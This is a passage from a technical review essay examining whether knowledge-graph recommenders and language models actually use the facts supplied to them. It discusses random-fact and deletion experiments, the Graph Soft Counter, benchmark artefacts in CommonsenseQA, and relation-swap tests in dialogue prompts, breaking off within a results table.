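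### False facts compared with missing facts

The next table shows the percentage of MRR that six of the systems lost when every fact was random, followed by the percentage they lost when every fact was missing. Negative numbers are gains.

| | ML-1M | Amazon-Books | BX | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFKG | 0.2 / 0.0 | 13.0 / 4.2 | −0.5 / −0.5 | 6.8 / 2.3 |
| KGIN | 3.3 / 12.9 | 5.4 / 1.7 | 10.2 / 8.8 | 7.0 / −6.0 |
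| RippleNet | 1.6 / 6.3 | 7.7 / 3.4 | 5.6 / −0.5 | 1.0 / −2.6 |
| KTUP | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / −0.9 | −0.2 / 0.9 | 1.0 / −4.2 |
| KGAT | 0.9 / −0.1 | 4.8 / −0.1 | 5.4 / 3.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |
| KGRec | 4.4 / 46.2 | 3.9 / 8.5 | 6.8 / 24.2 | 11.4 / 19.4 |

Across all ten systems, accuracy was higher with the true graph than with the random one in 36 of 40 combinations, though the median drop in accuracy from using the random graph was under 2%. This is more favourable to knowledge graphs than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues correctly stress that accuracy "does not necessarily decrease", but it nearly always decreased slightly when the graph was completely falsified.

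CFKG lost 13.0% on Amazon-Books with random facts and 4.2% with none, so the true facts contributed about 4% and the random facts caused the rest of the loss. Some systems therefore do not learn to ignore a bad graph, even when they are retrained with it.

KGRec shows the opposite pattern. On ML-1M it lost almost half its MRR without facts but only 4.4% with random ones. It seems to depend much more on the graph having edges than on those edges being true. KGCN behaved similarly in Raman and colleagues' frozen test. KGRec shows that retraining does not remove this problem when a system's design assumes a graph.

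The noise is hard to judge because the tables don't include the spread across the five runs. Deleting every fact is nearly the same test as using the Self KG, so comparing the two results gives an indirect check. They agree to within about one percentage point for every system on ML-1M, but can differ much more on Last.FM, where KGIN lost 4.3% with the Self KG and gained 6.0% with full deletion. Small differences on Last.FM are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

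Zhang and colleagues mostly kept the settings they had tuned for the original graph, which could favour that graph. When they retuned four systems on two datasets, the results changed by 1.5% on average. This is about as large as the typical effect of the graph, though they regard it as minimal.

They also removed the five most common relations in each graph, one at a time, from four systems. MRR rose in 47.5% of cases, about what would be expected if no single relation mattered much and MRR rose or fell by chance.

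### New users

Developers often justify using a knowledge graph on the grounds that it helps with cold-start users, who have almost no recorded data. To simulate such users, Zhang and colleagues took a random 10% of users with more than 25 recorded choices and left only one, three or five of each user's choices in the training data.

On Amazon-Books, the graph clearly helped. With three choices per user, all ten systems did worse both when every fact was random and when every fact was missing. CFKG lost 25% of its MRR with random facts and 13% with none, while RippleNet lost 22% and 7%. On BX, the results were mixed. KGRec lost 31% in both conditions and KGIN lost at least 25%, but RippleNet improved by 7% with random facts and 12% with none.

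The Last.FM results are too unstable to use. With three choices per user, making all of KGCN's facts random more than doubled its MRR, but with five choices it lowered MRR by 28%. The sample is probably very small, because Last.FM has only 21,173 recorded choices. At most about 800 users can have more than 25 choices, and a tenth of them is about 80 people.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that graphs have more influence, good or bad, on cold-start users and in sparser datasets. Most systems changed least on ML-1M, which has by far the most choices per user. They say that RippleNet and KGRec make the best use of their graphs, and suggest this is because both use attention to give less weight to unhelpful facts. That may be right for RippleNet on some datasets, but KGRec's high scores after deletion partly reflect its need for edges of any kind. Zhang and colleagues also recommend keeping the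 knowledge graph separate from the users' choices, unlike CFKG, and respecting the direction of edges, unlike KGCN.

### Comparison with tuned baselines

Changing a system's graph while keeping the rest of the system fixed shows what the facts add to that system, but not whether a simpler system without any facts would have done better. Ananyeva, Lashinin and Kuznetsova (2022), in *Revisiting the performance evaluation of knowledge-aware recommender systems*, compared eight knowledge-graph recommenders with methods that use only the users' recorded choices. These included ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already chose, and EASE, a linear model that can be solved directly, without repeated passes over the data.

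They also included four neural models that represent the users' choices as a graph but are given no other facts. They tuned each model for up to 24 hours. The datasets were MovieLens-1M, Amazon-Books and TTRS, which records the spending of 50,000 bank customers. The table gives Recall@10, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top ten recommendations.

| | MovieLens-1M | TTRS | Amazon-Books |
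|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.163 | 0.322 | 0.149 |
| EASE | 0.205 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| Best neural model with choices only (SGL) | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.103 |
| Best model with a knowledge graph | 0.169 (KGAT) | 0.349 (CKE) | 0.077 (CKE) |

EASE performed best on all three datasets, and on Amazon-Books it found twice as many of the held-out items as the best knowledge-graph model. ItemKNN did nearly as well as EASE on Amazon-Books, but some knowledge-graph models beat it on the other two datasets.

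Ananyeva and colleagues attribute the earlier, more favorable results to weak comparisons. The papers that introduced the knowledge-graph models mostly used older matrix-factorization methods as baselines and often did not tune them properly, and the original RippleNet paper had no baseline that used only users' choices.

The tuning in the new comparison was not quite equal either. On MovieLens-1M, 24 hours was enough to try all six settings planned for EASE but only 89 of the 375 for KGAT. Better tuning might close the smaller gaps but is unlikely to close the one on Amazon-Books.

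The models in this comparison differ in much more than their facts, and neither study tested EASE with the facts added, so the comparison does not show that the facts are useless. Ananyeva and colleagues suspect that the knowledge-graph models learn less from users' choices because training gives more weight to the graph. If so, each of these models could benefit from a graph and still be a poor choice overall.

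### Random facts in language models

Two studies from 2023 retrained BERT-style language models on bad knowledge. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the study designs are still useful.

Fu and colleagues extended their test of ERNIE to four more models that take in facts alongside text. They supplied the facts during fine-tuning, the final round of training on a particular task. They used *aligned* facts, which match the text, and random facts, and they also gave some models Gaussian noise, which is random numbers in place of facts.

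The models performed almost the same with aligned facts, random facts and noise. In recognizing medical terms, K-BERT, which inserts facts into the sentence, had an F1 of 94.0 with aligned facts, 93.9 with random facts and 93.8 with noise, compared with 92.5 for plain BERT. LUKE, which adds entity information to the RoBERTa model, scored 92.3, 92.4 and 92.3, in the same order, on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. ERNIE scored 75.1 on Open Entity with noise, keeping most of its gain over BERT.

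Fu and colleagues think the models treat every fact as noise because the knowledge bases are too large and complex to sort out during fine-tuning. Noise would then improve results through regularization, because a model trained on slightly disturbed inputs is less able to memorize its examples and may do better on new ones.

To test the first part of the idea, they appended varying numbers of triples to the text given to BERT. On FewRel, a benchmark in which the model names the relation between two entities, the gap between BERT's scores with aligned and random triples peaked at 2.8 points, when each entity mention had a 20% chance of receiving a triple. The gap shrank to 0.9 points when they added every available triple.

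They therefore pruned the knowledge, replacing Wikidata's facts about more than 80 million entities with short descriptions built from Wikidata types and the 117,000 concepts in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the model now received (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal).

On FewRel, F1 was 87.3 with the right concepts, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 for BERT with none. The content of the knowledge therefore mattered here, and random knowledge was worse than none. On Open Entity, F1 was only 0.4 points higher with the right concepts than with random ones, which is within the variation between runs. On TACRED, another relation benchmark, the difference was 5.5 points, but it is unreliable because the random version's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.8).

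In a smaller trial on examples from TACRED, ChatGPT's accuracy was 88% both without triples and with ordinary Wikidata triples, and 92% with concepts. The trial did not test random concepts, so the improvement could have come from something other than the concepts' content.

### False facts during pretraining

Some of the models that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned correct facts. ERNIE and LUKE both use entity knowledge in pretraining, the long first round of training, so random facts during fine-tuning could not undo everything they had learned. In *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) changed the facts during pretraining.

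They trained BERT from scratch on 14.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs after altering 93% of them. They also pretrained ERNIE and K-Adapter, a model that learns facts in add-on modules, with most of their Wikidata knowledge altered. *Factual substitution* replaces an entity with another of the same type, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" becomes "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple". *Ontological substitution* replaces it with an entity of a different type, as in "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple".

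The models did learn from the false facts. On LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about real facts, BERT's score fell from 28.2 to 11.6 after factual substitution and 10.3 after ontological substitution. ERNIE's score fell less, from 29.2 to 25.3 and 25.7 respectively.

Yet after fine-tuning on other tasks, the altered models did about as well as the originals. BERT's accuracy went from 88.6 to 88.4 on fact checking and from 50.36 to 50.38 on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark. Cao and colleagues made 34 such comparisons across the three models and two kinds of substitution. Only two showed a statistically significant difference, and the largest fall among the other 32 was 1.4 points. Five runs per condition were enough to detect large effects but could have missed small ones.

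Both exceptions involved ERNIE on FewRel, where accuracy dropped from 88.4 to 86.9 in one and 85.2 in the other. Cao and colleagues attribute this to information leakage, because the benchmark and ERNIE's facts come from the same source. This overlap is a fair reason not to generalize from FewRel, but the drops are still evidence that ERNIE can use correct facts when they bear closely on the answer.

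The examples in the paper suggest that the substitutions follow a fixed mapping, with Lorde replacing Cicero and Disney replacing Rome. If so, the altered text has the same pattern of facts under different names, much like the graph with two exchanged labels, and BERT could still learn from it how sentences about people and places work. The result shows that correct facts made little difference to these tasks. It doesn't show that a model could do without factual text altogether, because Cao and colleagues had no condition in which the facts were missing.

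### Why true facts make so little difference

One possible explanation is that added knowledge acts as regularization and helps whatever its content. If so, random facts should beat no facts. K-BERT's results fit this, although Fu and colleagues took its no-knowledge score from an earlier paper. LUKE's results are weaker support because LUKE builds on RoBERTa but was compared with BERT-large, so the gain may come from the better starting model. In the recommender results, random facts were worse than no facts in 25 of 40 combinations and better in only 13. Four of those 13 involve KGRec, whose performance nearly collapsed without edges, which looks more like a design fault than a benefit of noise. The FewRel results also go against the regularization explanation, because BERT scored lower with random concepts than with none. Regularization therefore probably explains some gains in language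 models and few in recommenders.

Redundant knowledge seems a better explanation for the recommenders. A user's 95 film choices already reveal a taste for science fiction, so a fact about genre adds little. If this is right, knowledge should help more when users have made few choices, and the cold-start results on Amazon-Books agree. The results are mixed on BX, where users have the fewest choices, which shows that the facts also have to be relevant and the system has to be able to use them. For language models, the redundancy comes from what they learned from text before they were given a graph.

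Weak baselines explain inflated claims about whole systems, but they cannot explain why a system scores about the same with a random graph as with its own.

The choice of benchmark can explain why correct facts matter in some tests more than in others. Recognizing a name or classifying a relation depends largely on the wording of the sentence, which a model can also learn from false sentences. Correct facts mattered most on FewRel, which shares its source with the supplied knowledge. The same was true of CommonsenseQA's source in Raman and colleagues' tests. A null result on a benchmark that a model can solve from the text alone is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do with facts it needed.

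## Taking the graph module apart

Altering a graph can show that a model depends on it, but reveals little about what the model computes from it. Wang and colleagues studied the computation more directly by pruning the graph encoders, or graph modules, of three question-answering models to find out which parts the models needed. They then built the simplest replacement they could from what was left. If the replacement is as accurate as the original, the benchmark doesn't require the original's extra complexity.

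Two of the three models were MHGRN and QA-GNN, which Aglionby and Teufel later tested with shuffled graphs. The third came from *KagNet* (2019), which introduced a module that encodes each path from question to answer with an LSTM, a network for sequences. All three used RoBERTa-Large as the text encoder.

### What pruning removed

A graph module receives several kinds of information about a subgraph. *Node embeddings* are vectors that represent the entities, so "desk" and "volcano" have different vectors. Each edge has a relation, and each entity may have a *node type*, which records whether it comes from the question, the candidate answer or elsewhere in the graph. QA-GNN adds a relevance score, a language model's estimate of how closely each entity relates to the question.

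Wang and colleagues pruned the modules with sparse variational dropout, a method that other researchers had developed for compressing networks. It gives every weight a mean and a noise level, and training maximizes

*L* = *L*_D − KL(*q*(*w*) ‖ *p*(*w*))

The first term measures how well the noisy weights *w* predict the correct answers. The second compares the learned distribution of the weights, *q*, with a prior, *p*, that favours noise. Noise in a weight that matters makes the predictions worse, so training keeps it low. The noise in the other weights grows without limit, and the method sets those weights to zero. The share of weights that survive in a layer indicates how much the model depends on that layer.

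In all three models, almost none of the weights that process the initial node embeddings survived. QA-GNN's layer for relevance scores also disappeared. QA-GNN's last layer, which produces the score, kept the largest share of its weights. Its edge encoder, which combines an edge's relation with the types of the two nodes the edge connects, also kept a large share.

Pruning did not reduce accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, KagNet rose from 69.0% to 70.5%, MHGRN from 71.1% to 72.7% and QA-GNN from 73.4% to 73.6%. Unless marked otherwise, CommonsenseQA scores here and below are for an "in-house" test set, which researchers split off from the public training data because the official test answers are secret.

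The layers that set QA-GNN's attention weights also shrank substantially. If they vanished, the model would give all of an entity's neighbours equal attention, and listing the most heavily weighted paths would not help explain its answers.

The KagNet result is weak evidence because RoBERTa-Large scores 68.7% without a graph and KagNet's module added only 0.3 points, so there was little to lose by pruning it. The pruning also took place during training. Like training on random facts, it shows that a model can learn to do without node embeddings, but an ordinary QA-GNN might still use them. The entities also matter before the module runs, because a program uses their names to extract the subgraph.

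Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result by another method in *Great Truths are Always Simple*. They removed QA-GNN's text encoder and compressed each node embedding to a single number. These changes did not seriously reduce the graph module's accuracy, but deleting a large share of the edges did. They conclude that the relations are what the module needs, but deleting an edge removes a connection as well as a label, so this test can't separate their effects.

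### The Graph Soft Counter

Wang and colleagues' replacement, the Graph Soft Counter, keeps the edge encoder and discards nearly everything else. Each node and edge holds one number instead of a long vector. The subgraph includes a *context node*, an extra node that stands for the question and candidate answer together and has links to the entities they mention. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The edge encoder gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, based only on its relation and the types of its two nodes. Every node starts at 0.
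2. Each edge adds the current value of the node where it starts to its own value.
3. Each node takes as its new value the sum of the edges that arrive at it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run once more. The context node's final value is the graph score, which the model adds to the text score.

Written out, with *w* for the edge encoder's values and *c* for the context node, the graph score is

*S*(graph) = Σ [ *w*(*u*, *c*) + Σ *w*(*v*, *u*) ]

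where the outer sum covers every node *u* with an edge to *c*, and the inner sum covers every node *v* with an edge to *u*.

Take the question about the child at a desk again, with invented edge values. Suppose the encoder gives 0.6 to an AtLocation edge from a question entity to an answer entity, 0.4 to a SoldAt edge between the same types, and 0.3 to the link from the answer entity to the context node. (A real subgraph also has a reverse copy of each edge and links for the question's entities.)

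The graph for *schoolroom* has three edges: child to schoolroom (0.6), desk to schoolroom (0.6) and schoolroom to context (0.3). In the first round, the schoolroom node receives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the context node receives 0.3. In the second round, the edge from schoolroom to context becomes 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, which is also the graph score. For *furniture store*, the only fact is the SoldAt edge from desk, so the score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

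The table adds the text scores of the two weaker models from the earlier example, and repeats two of its perturbations.

| | Schoolroom | Furniture store |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 |
| Relations swapped on the desk edges | 1.0 + 1.3 = 2.3 | 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 (wrong) |
| False fact (child, SoldAt, furniture store) added | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6 (wrong) |

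With these values, the counter fails after both changes. It fails after the swap because the labels affect its score, as they did for the frozen models that lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA when Raman and colleagues swapped relations. It fails after the false fact because any extra edge raises the total, even an irrelevant one. So a model can be sensitive to relation labels even if it only uses them to look up a value for each edge and add up the values.

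### How well a tally does

Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder version that counted how often each combination of relation and node types occurred in the subgraph and passed the counts to a small two-layer network.

Jiang and colleagues built a slightly richer model, SAFE. It lists every path of one or two edges between a question entity and an answer entity, removes the entity names, and counts how often each remaining sequence of relations and node types occurs. A small network assigns each sequence a value. The model then adds up these values, weighted by the counts, and rescales the total.

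The next table gives test accuracy in percent, all with RoBERTa-Large. The parameter counts cover the graph module only.

| | Learnable parameters | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Plain edge count with a small network | – | 74.1 | – |
| SAFE | 4,700 | 74.0 | 69.2 |
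| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5 | 70.3 |

(The layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list for the counter multiply out to about 1,600 parameters, even fewer than the 3,000 they report.)

The counter leads QA-GNN by about one point on CommonsenseQA, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9 between training runs. On the official test the two are nearly equal, at 76.2% and 76.1%. The lead on OpenBookQA looks larger, but QA-GNN's three runs there ranged from 64.8% to 70.2%. QA-GNN's developers originally reported an average of 70.5%, but they had picked the best version of each model by its test score. Wang and colleagues recalculated the average using validation scores to pick the versions, which is the proper method. The safer conclusion is that the counter does as well as QA-GNN, not better.

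### What the graph contributes

On CommonsenseQA the counter is 5.8 points more accurate than the text encoder alone. This seems to conflict with Aglionby and Teufel's finding that QA-GNN did just as well with another question's graph. But their QA-GNN averaged 70.3% over ten runs, well below the 73.4% in the table, so the large module may have learned to use the graph less well in their experiments.

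Jiang and colleagues' experiments with less training data suggest that the graph module's size is part of the problem. With a fifth of the CommonsenseQA training questions, RoBERTa-Large scored 58.5% alone, 50.2% with QA-GNN and 65.2% with SAFE. A big module can apparently interfere with the text encoder, which a tiny one has little capacity to do. Training the counter on shuffled graphs would test its gain better than comparing it with a separately trained baseline.

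The gain also varies a lot on OpenBookQA. SAFE added 0.2 points to BERT-Large, 4.4 to RoBERTa-Large and 8.7 to a version of RoBERTa that also receives retrieved science text. ConceptNet was the same each time, so these figures can't measure the value of its facts in general.

The pruning results suggest that the relations matter, and both small models use them. But the published comparisons don't include a counter that gives every edge the same value, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on the relation labels.

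There is stronger evidence against a need for multi-step reasoning. An edge adds the same amount to the counter's score regardless of which other edges it joins, so the score can't reflect whether two facts form a sensible chain. SAFE's score partly can, because SAFE gives each sequence of two relations its own value, but SAFE is no more accurate. The counter also did best when its subgraph contained only the entities named in the question and answer. When Wang and colleagues included intermediate entities, up to a total of 256 nodes, accuracy was between 72.8% and 74.4%. A high score on either benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model reasons through chains of facts, however many layers its graph module has.

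Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that the counter also outperforms other graph networks on MetaQA, a set of questions about films.

### Does the original module count?

Wang and colleagues ask in the title of their paper whether a graph network is a counter. Their results don't quite answer the question, because two programs can get the same score by different methods.

Wang and colleagues compared which questions each model answered correctly. The counter's correct answers overlapped most with those of another run of the counter, followed by those of QA-GNN, MHGRN and RoBERTa alone, in that order. They infer that the counter's reasoning ability "basically covers" that of the other modules.

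This is also the order of the models' accuracy, and more accurate models overlap more with any other model. If the counter is right on 74.5% of questions and QA-GNN on 73.4%, both will be right on about 55% even if their successes are unrelated. For the counter and RoBERTa alone, the figure is 51%. Even two runs of the counter overlapped on only 69%, so which questions any one model gets right depends a good deal on chance.

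A more telling test would distinguish the two hypotheses by rearranging the graph's edges so that the number of each type stays the same but the chains are broken. If QA-GNN's answers stayed the same, that would support the view that the model counts edges. The overlap result and the pruning of the attention layers are compatible with that view but don't establish it.

The counter is also a little harder to interpret than it looks. Wang and colleagues published the 30 edge types with the highest values in a trained counter, taking higher values to mean more important edges. The top nine all join two entities from the question. Such an edge is normally in the subgraph of every candidate answer and adds the same amount to each score, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. The highest value for an edge that involves the answer is 0.31, for "is" between an answer entity and a question entity.

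### Why counts can predict answers on CommonsenseQA

The way the benchmark was built may explain why such a simple method works. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took an entity from ConceptNet, such as "river", and three others to which it has the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" (all AtLocation). Crowd workers then wrote three questions about rivers, one for each of these answers. For every question, they added a fourth option from ConceptNet with the same relation to "river" and made up a fifth. One worker asked where on a river a person could fill an upright cup, and the options were waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain.

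The correct answer and three of the four wrong answers therefore always had an edge to an entity in the question, but the invented option might not. In a note on TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, the benchmark's makers point out that a model with access to ConceptNet may be able to filter out the invented option and choose from four answers instead of five. TAU NLP later stopped accepting entries that use ConceptNet.

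A rough calculation shows how much this could add to accuracy. RoBERTa-Large alone gets 31.3% of the questions wrong. If its errors fall evenly on the four wrong options, the invented option accounts for about 7.8 points. If the graph always let the model rule out this option, and the model's second choice was right in 70% of those cases, accuracy would rise by about 5.5 points, nearly the counter's entire gain. These assumptions are generous, since ConceptNet surely links some invented options to the question by chance, and the program that matches words to entities may miss some genuine links. Still, a large part of the gain could come from a trace of how the questions were made. Removing the invented option from every question and measuring the gain again would test this.

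The published edge values don't support the simplest version of this explanation. AtLocation edges between question and answer aren't among the top 30, so the counter gives them a value of 0.04 at most, even though 47.3% of the questions come from AtLocation. But other kinds of edge could also mark the invented option, and the paper doesn't state which benchmark the values come from.

Counts can also work for a more legitimate reason. An answer with many links to the question's entities is likely to be on the same topic, which is some evidence that it is right. This would apply to benchmarks that don't come from ConceptNet. SAFE's gains on three of those were 0.6 points on SocialIQA (social situations), 1.9 on PIQA (physical common sense) and 4.0 on CoPA (causes and effects), compared with 5.3 on CommonsenseQA. The CoPA figure is based on only 500 training questions.

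Whether the tally reflects a question's topic or an artefact, it has little to do with the particular relation between the two things in the question. Talmor and colleagues didn't show the workers the relation, and many questions turned out to be about something else, such as "What do audiences clap for?", which began as an AtLocation fact.

### How much knowledge reaches a language model's weights

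Models such as ERNIE and K-Adapter have no separate graph module to prune, because training on a knowledge graph changes the language model itself. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, compared the vector for each entity before and after that training. They trained a small network to reproduce the new vectors by mixing each entity's old vector with those of its neighbours in the graph. If a neighbour makes up a large share of the mixture, the model has probably integrated the fact that links the two entities. They counted a fact as integrated if that share was above 0.1.

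By this measure, both models had integrated fewer than 30% of the facts, and under 0.01% of those about numbers and dates. When Hou and colleagues removed the non-integrated facts from the knowledge, the enhanced models did as well as before. The models also did better on test examples that involved integrated facts, which suggests that the measure detects real integration.

The 30% figure depends on the threshold, which Hou and colleagues chose heuristically. The shares for each entity add up to one, so no entity can have more than nine integrated facts, however many the model has learned. The method also measures change, so a fact that the language model already knew from ordinary text might not change the model's vectors and would then count as not integrated. The method does not use relation labels, so it can show that a model came to associate two entities but not that it learned how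 they are related.

The low figure is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that random facts often worked as well as true ones in these models. If most facts are never stored in the weights, whether they are true can't make much difference.

### Inside a model that reads facts from its prompt

More recent work looks at language models that receive triples as text. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 5,000 film questions from MetaQA that each require a single fact. Each prompt held up to 20 triples, including the one with the answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if it did not match the correct one closely enough.

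Two measurements were taken while the model wrote its answer. The first, structural shortcut reliance, is the attention to the triples on the shortest path from question to answer, minus the attention to everything else. The second, the semantic alignment score, is the similarity between the model's internal vector for each answer word and its vector for the closest supplied triple.

Hallucinated answers had slightly more attention on the shortest path, and their alignment was lower. Both differences are statistically significant, but with 5,000 questions even a tiny difference would be. The correlations with whether an answer was hallucinated are 0.05 for attention and 0.15 for alignment in absolute value, so the two measurements account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation.

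Li and colleagues then split the answers at the median of each measurement. With high alignment and attention spread beyond the path, 5.0% of answers were hallucinated. With low alignment, the rate was 22.2% when attention was spread out and 10.9% when it was concentrated on the path. That lower rate goes against the idea that concentrating on the path is a harmful shortcut. When a question needs only one fact, the path is that fact, so a good reader should concentrate on it.

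The alignment result is more useful here. Wrong answers were more common when the model's internal state had less in common with the supplied facts, and Li and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on what it learned in training. But this is only a correlation. A model that misread the triples or mixed up two films might also show low alignment without relying on what it learned in training. Li and colleagues also supplied only true facts, so right answers could have come from training too.

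## Changing the facts in a language model's prompt

One can test whether a language model's answer comes from its prompt or its training by changing the facts in the prompt. That the model may be unfamiliar with corrupted facts is less of a concern here than with the frozen graph encoders, because a large language model has learned from all kinds of text, including much that is false or garbled.

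### Swapping relations in a conversation

Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026), in *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*, a talk at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL, kept the entities in the supplied facts fixed and changed only the relation between them. Their prompt gave the topic of a conversation and some knowledge about it, and told the model to use the knowledge to continue the conversation naturally in one to three sentences. The knowledge came in three versions:

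- *Intact:* Iron Man, starred_actor, Robert Downey Jr.
- *Swapped:* Iron Man, written_by, Robert Downey Jr.
- *Absent:* only the names of the two entities

They used 3,216 turns from OpenDialKG, a set of human conversations linked to facts from the Freebase graph, and 778 turns from WoW-KG, which they built by adding Wikidata facts to an existing set of conversations. The six models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama-3.1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

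To compare two responses, Okonkwo and Arpinar used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It relies on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in that order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have *m* and *n* words and the subsequence has *k*, the usual formula is

ROUGE-L = 2*k* / (*m* + *n*)

The relation sensitivity score is 1 − ROUGE-L between the response to the intact relation and the response to the swapped one. Identical responses score 0, and responses with no words in common score 1.

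The score measures changes in wording rather than meaning, so a harmless rewording can score more than twice as high as a false claim. For example, "Robert Downey Jr. starred in Iron Man" has seven words and "Robert Downey Jr. wrote Iron Man" has six. They share five words in order, so ROUGE-L is 10/13 and the sensitivity score is 0.23. "Iron Man stars Robert Downey Jr." means the same as the first sentence but shares only three words with it in order, so its sensitivity score is 0.54.

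Okonkwo and Arpinar then measured, in the same way, the difference between the responses to the intact and absent relations, and divided the sensitivity score by it. The table gives this ratio.

| | OpenDialKG | WoW-KG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.932 |

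Swapping the relation disturbed the responses 82% to 98% as much as removing it. Okonkwo and Arpinar conclude that current language models in this kind of dialogue mostly use the entities and not the relations.

### Why a ratio near one is ambiguous

They reason that if a wrong label has about the same effect as no label, the right label can't have added much. If a model did use relations, they expect swapping labels to disturb it far less than removing them, with a ratio of swap effect to removal effect near 0. But elsewhere in the same talk they predict the opposite, that the responses will diverge after a swap if the model uses the relation.

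The prediction of divergence makes more sense. A model that used the false relation would discuss Robert Downey Jr. as the writer of Iron Man, so its response could change at least as much as it would with no relation. A ratio near 0 would mean that the model responds the same way whether the relation is true or false, as a model that answers from memory might.

We can learn little from the ratio alone, as three hypothetical models show. The first does not use the relations it is given, and its wording hardly varies. The second follows whatever relation it is given. The third does not use the relations either, but it words its response differently every time.

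| | Difference after swapping | Difference after removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores relations, steady wording | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Obeys relations | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ignores relations, varied wording | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The absolute scores would identify the model with steady wording. Running the intact prompt twice and measuring how much the responses differ would distinguish the model that follows its prompt from the one with varied wording. The share of responses that stay exactly the same would also help, since an average of 0.5 could come from moderate changes in every turn or large changes in half of them. Okonkwo and Arpinar's slides give none of these three figures.

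In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, swapping changed the responses significantly less than removal did (*p* < 0.001). They present this as confirmation, but by their own interpretation a model that ignores relations should have a ratio of 1, and the test shows that the ratio is reliably below 1. The removal condition is also an imperfect reference point because it replaces the arrow notation with a plain list of names, and some of the difference it produces may come from the new format.

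Okonkwo and Arpinar also claim that larger models make less use of relations. The larger model has the higher ratio in five of the six pairs in the table, all except Qwen on WoW-KG. But a model that follows false relations can also have a high ratio, so larger models could instead be following false relations more closely.

### Remembered entities and misleading labels

Okonkwo and Arpinar propose two mechanisms. In *entity salience*, the model has learned so much about an entity in training that the label makes no difference. In their example, the true fact listed young-adult fiction as the genre of the novel *Blood Promise*, and the swapped fact listed it as the starring actor. The model wrote the same sentence both times, describing the book as a young adult fantasy novel in Richelle Mead's Vampire Academy series.

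The series and the author's name were not in the supplied fact, so the model must have drawn on its training. But this is a weak test of whether it can read relations. Young-adult fiction can't be an actor, so a person who saw that entry would probably take it for a mislabelled genre, as with the edge from a film to "comedy" in the recommender graphs. Many random swaps have the same problem.

Okonkwo and Arpinar also report correlations of −0.108 on OpenDialKG and −0.071 on WoW-KG in support of this mechanism. With thousands of turns, correlations this small easily reach statistical significance, but they account for only about 1% and 0.5% of the variation in ranks.

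The other mechanism is *surface-form confusion*, in which the model follows the wording of the false label. When the relation between the film *The Apostle* and Robert Duvall changed from "written_by" to "sport played", the response moved from Duvall's work on the film to his range as an actor, including baseball-related roles. The sensitivity score was 0.771. Okonkwo and Arpinar describe this as the right kind of change for the wrong reason, because the model treated the label as ordinary language rather than a formal relation.

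I don't find that distinction convincing. A model that brings up a sport after being given the label "sport played" is using the label's meaning, even if its response is poor. If we treat an unchanged response as ignoring the relation and a changed one as confusion, no response to a false relation could be evidence that the model uses relations. Human raters also preferred GPT-4o's responses to the true relation far more often than its responses to the swapped one, which would be surprising if the label had no effect.

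The experiment shows that a model can give a fluent and correct response without using a relation in its prompt. How often this happens is unclear. The task also makes it easy, because a model can continue a conversation without the supplied fact, so a question with a definite answer is a better test.

### Deleting facts from the graph

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, used such questions. They deleted facts from Freebase and then ran three systems that retrieve facts from it for a language model:

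- *RoG* has the language model propose sequences of relations, retrieves the paths that match them and gives those paths to the model.
- *ToG* has the language model search the graph step by step, keeping the most promising paths. Zhou and colleagues ran it with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023.
- *G-Retriever* extracts a small subgraph and supplies it to the language model as learned vectors.

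In one test, they deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. In another, they found the shortest paths between the entity in each question and the question's answer, chose one path at random and deleted one triple from it. They also ran each system without retrieval. They measured accuracy as the average share of a question's correct answers that appear in the output. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for WebQSP, where most questions need a single fact, and then for CWQ, where questions are more complex.

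| | RoG | ToG | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 76.8 / 57.5 | 44.2 / 48.9 | 53.4 / 35.4 |
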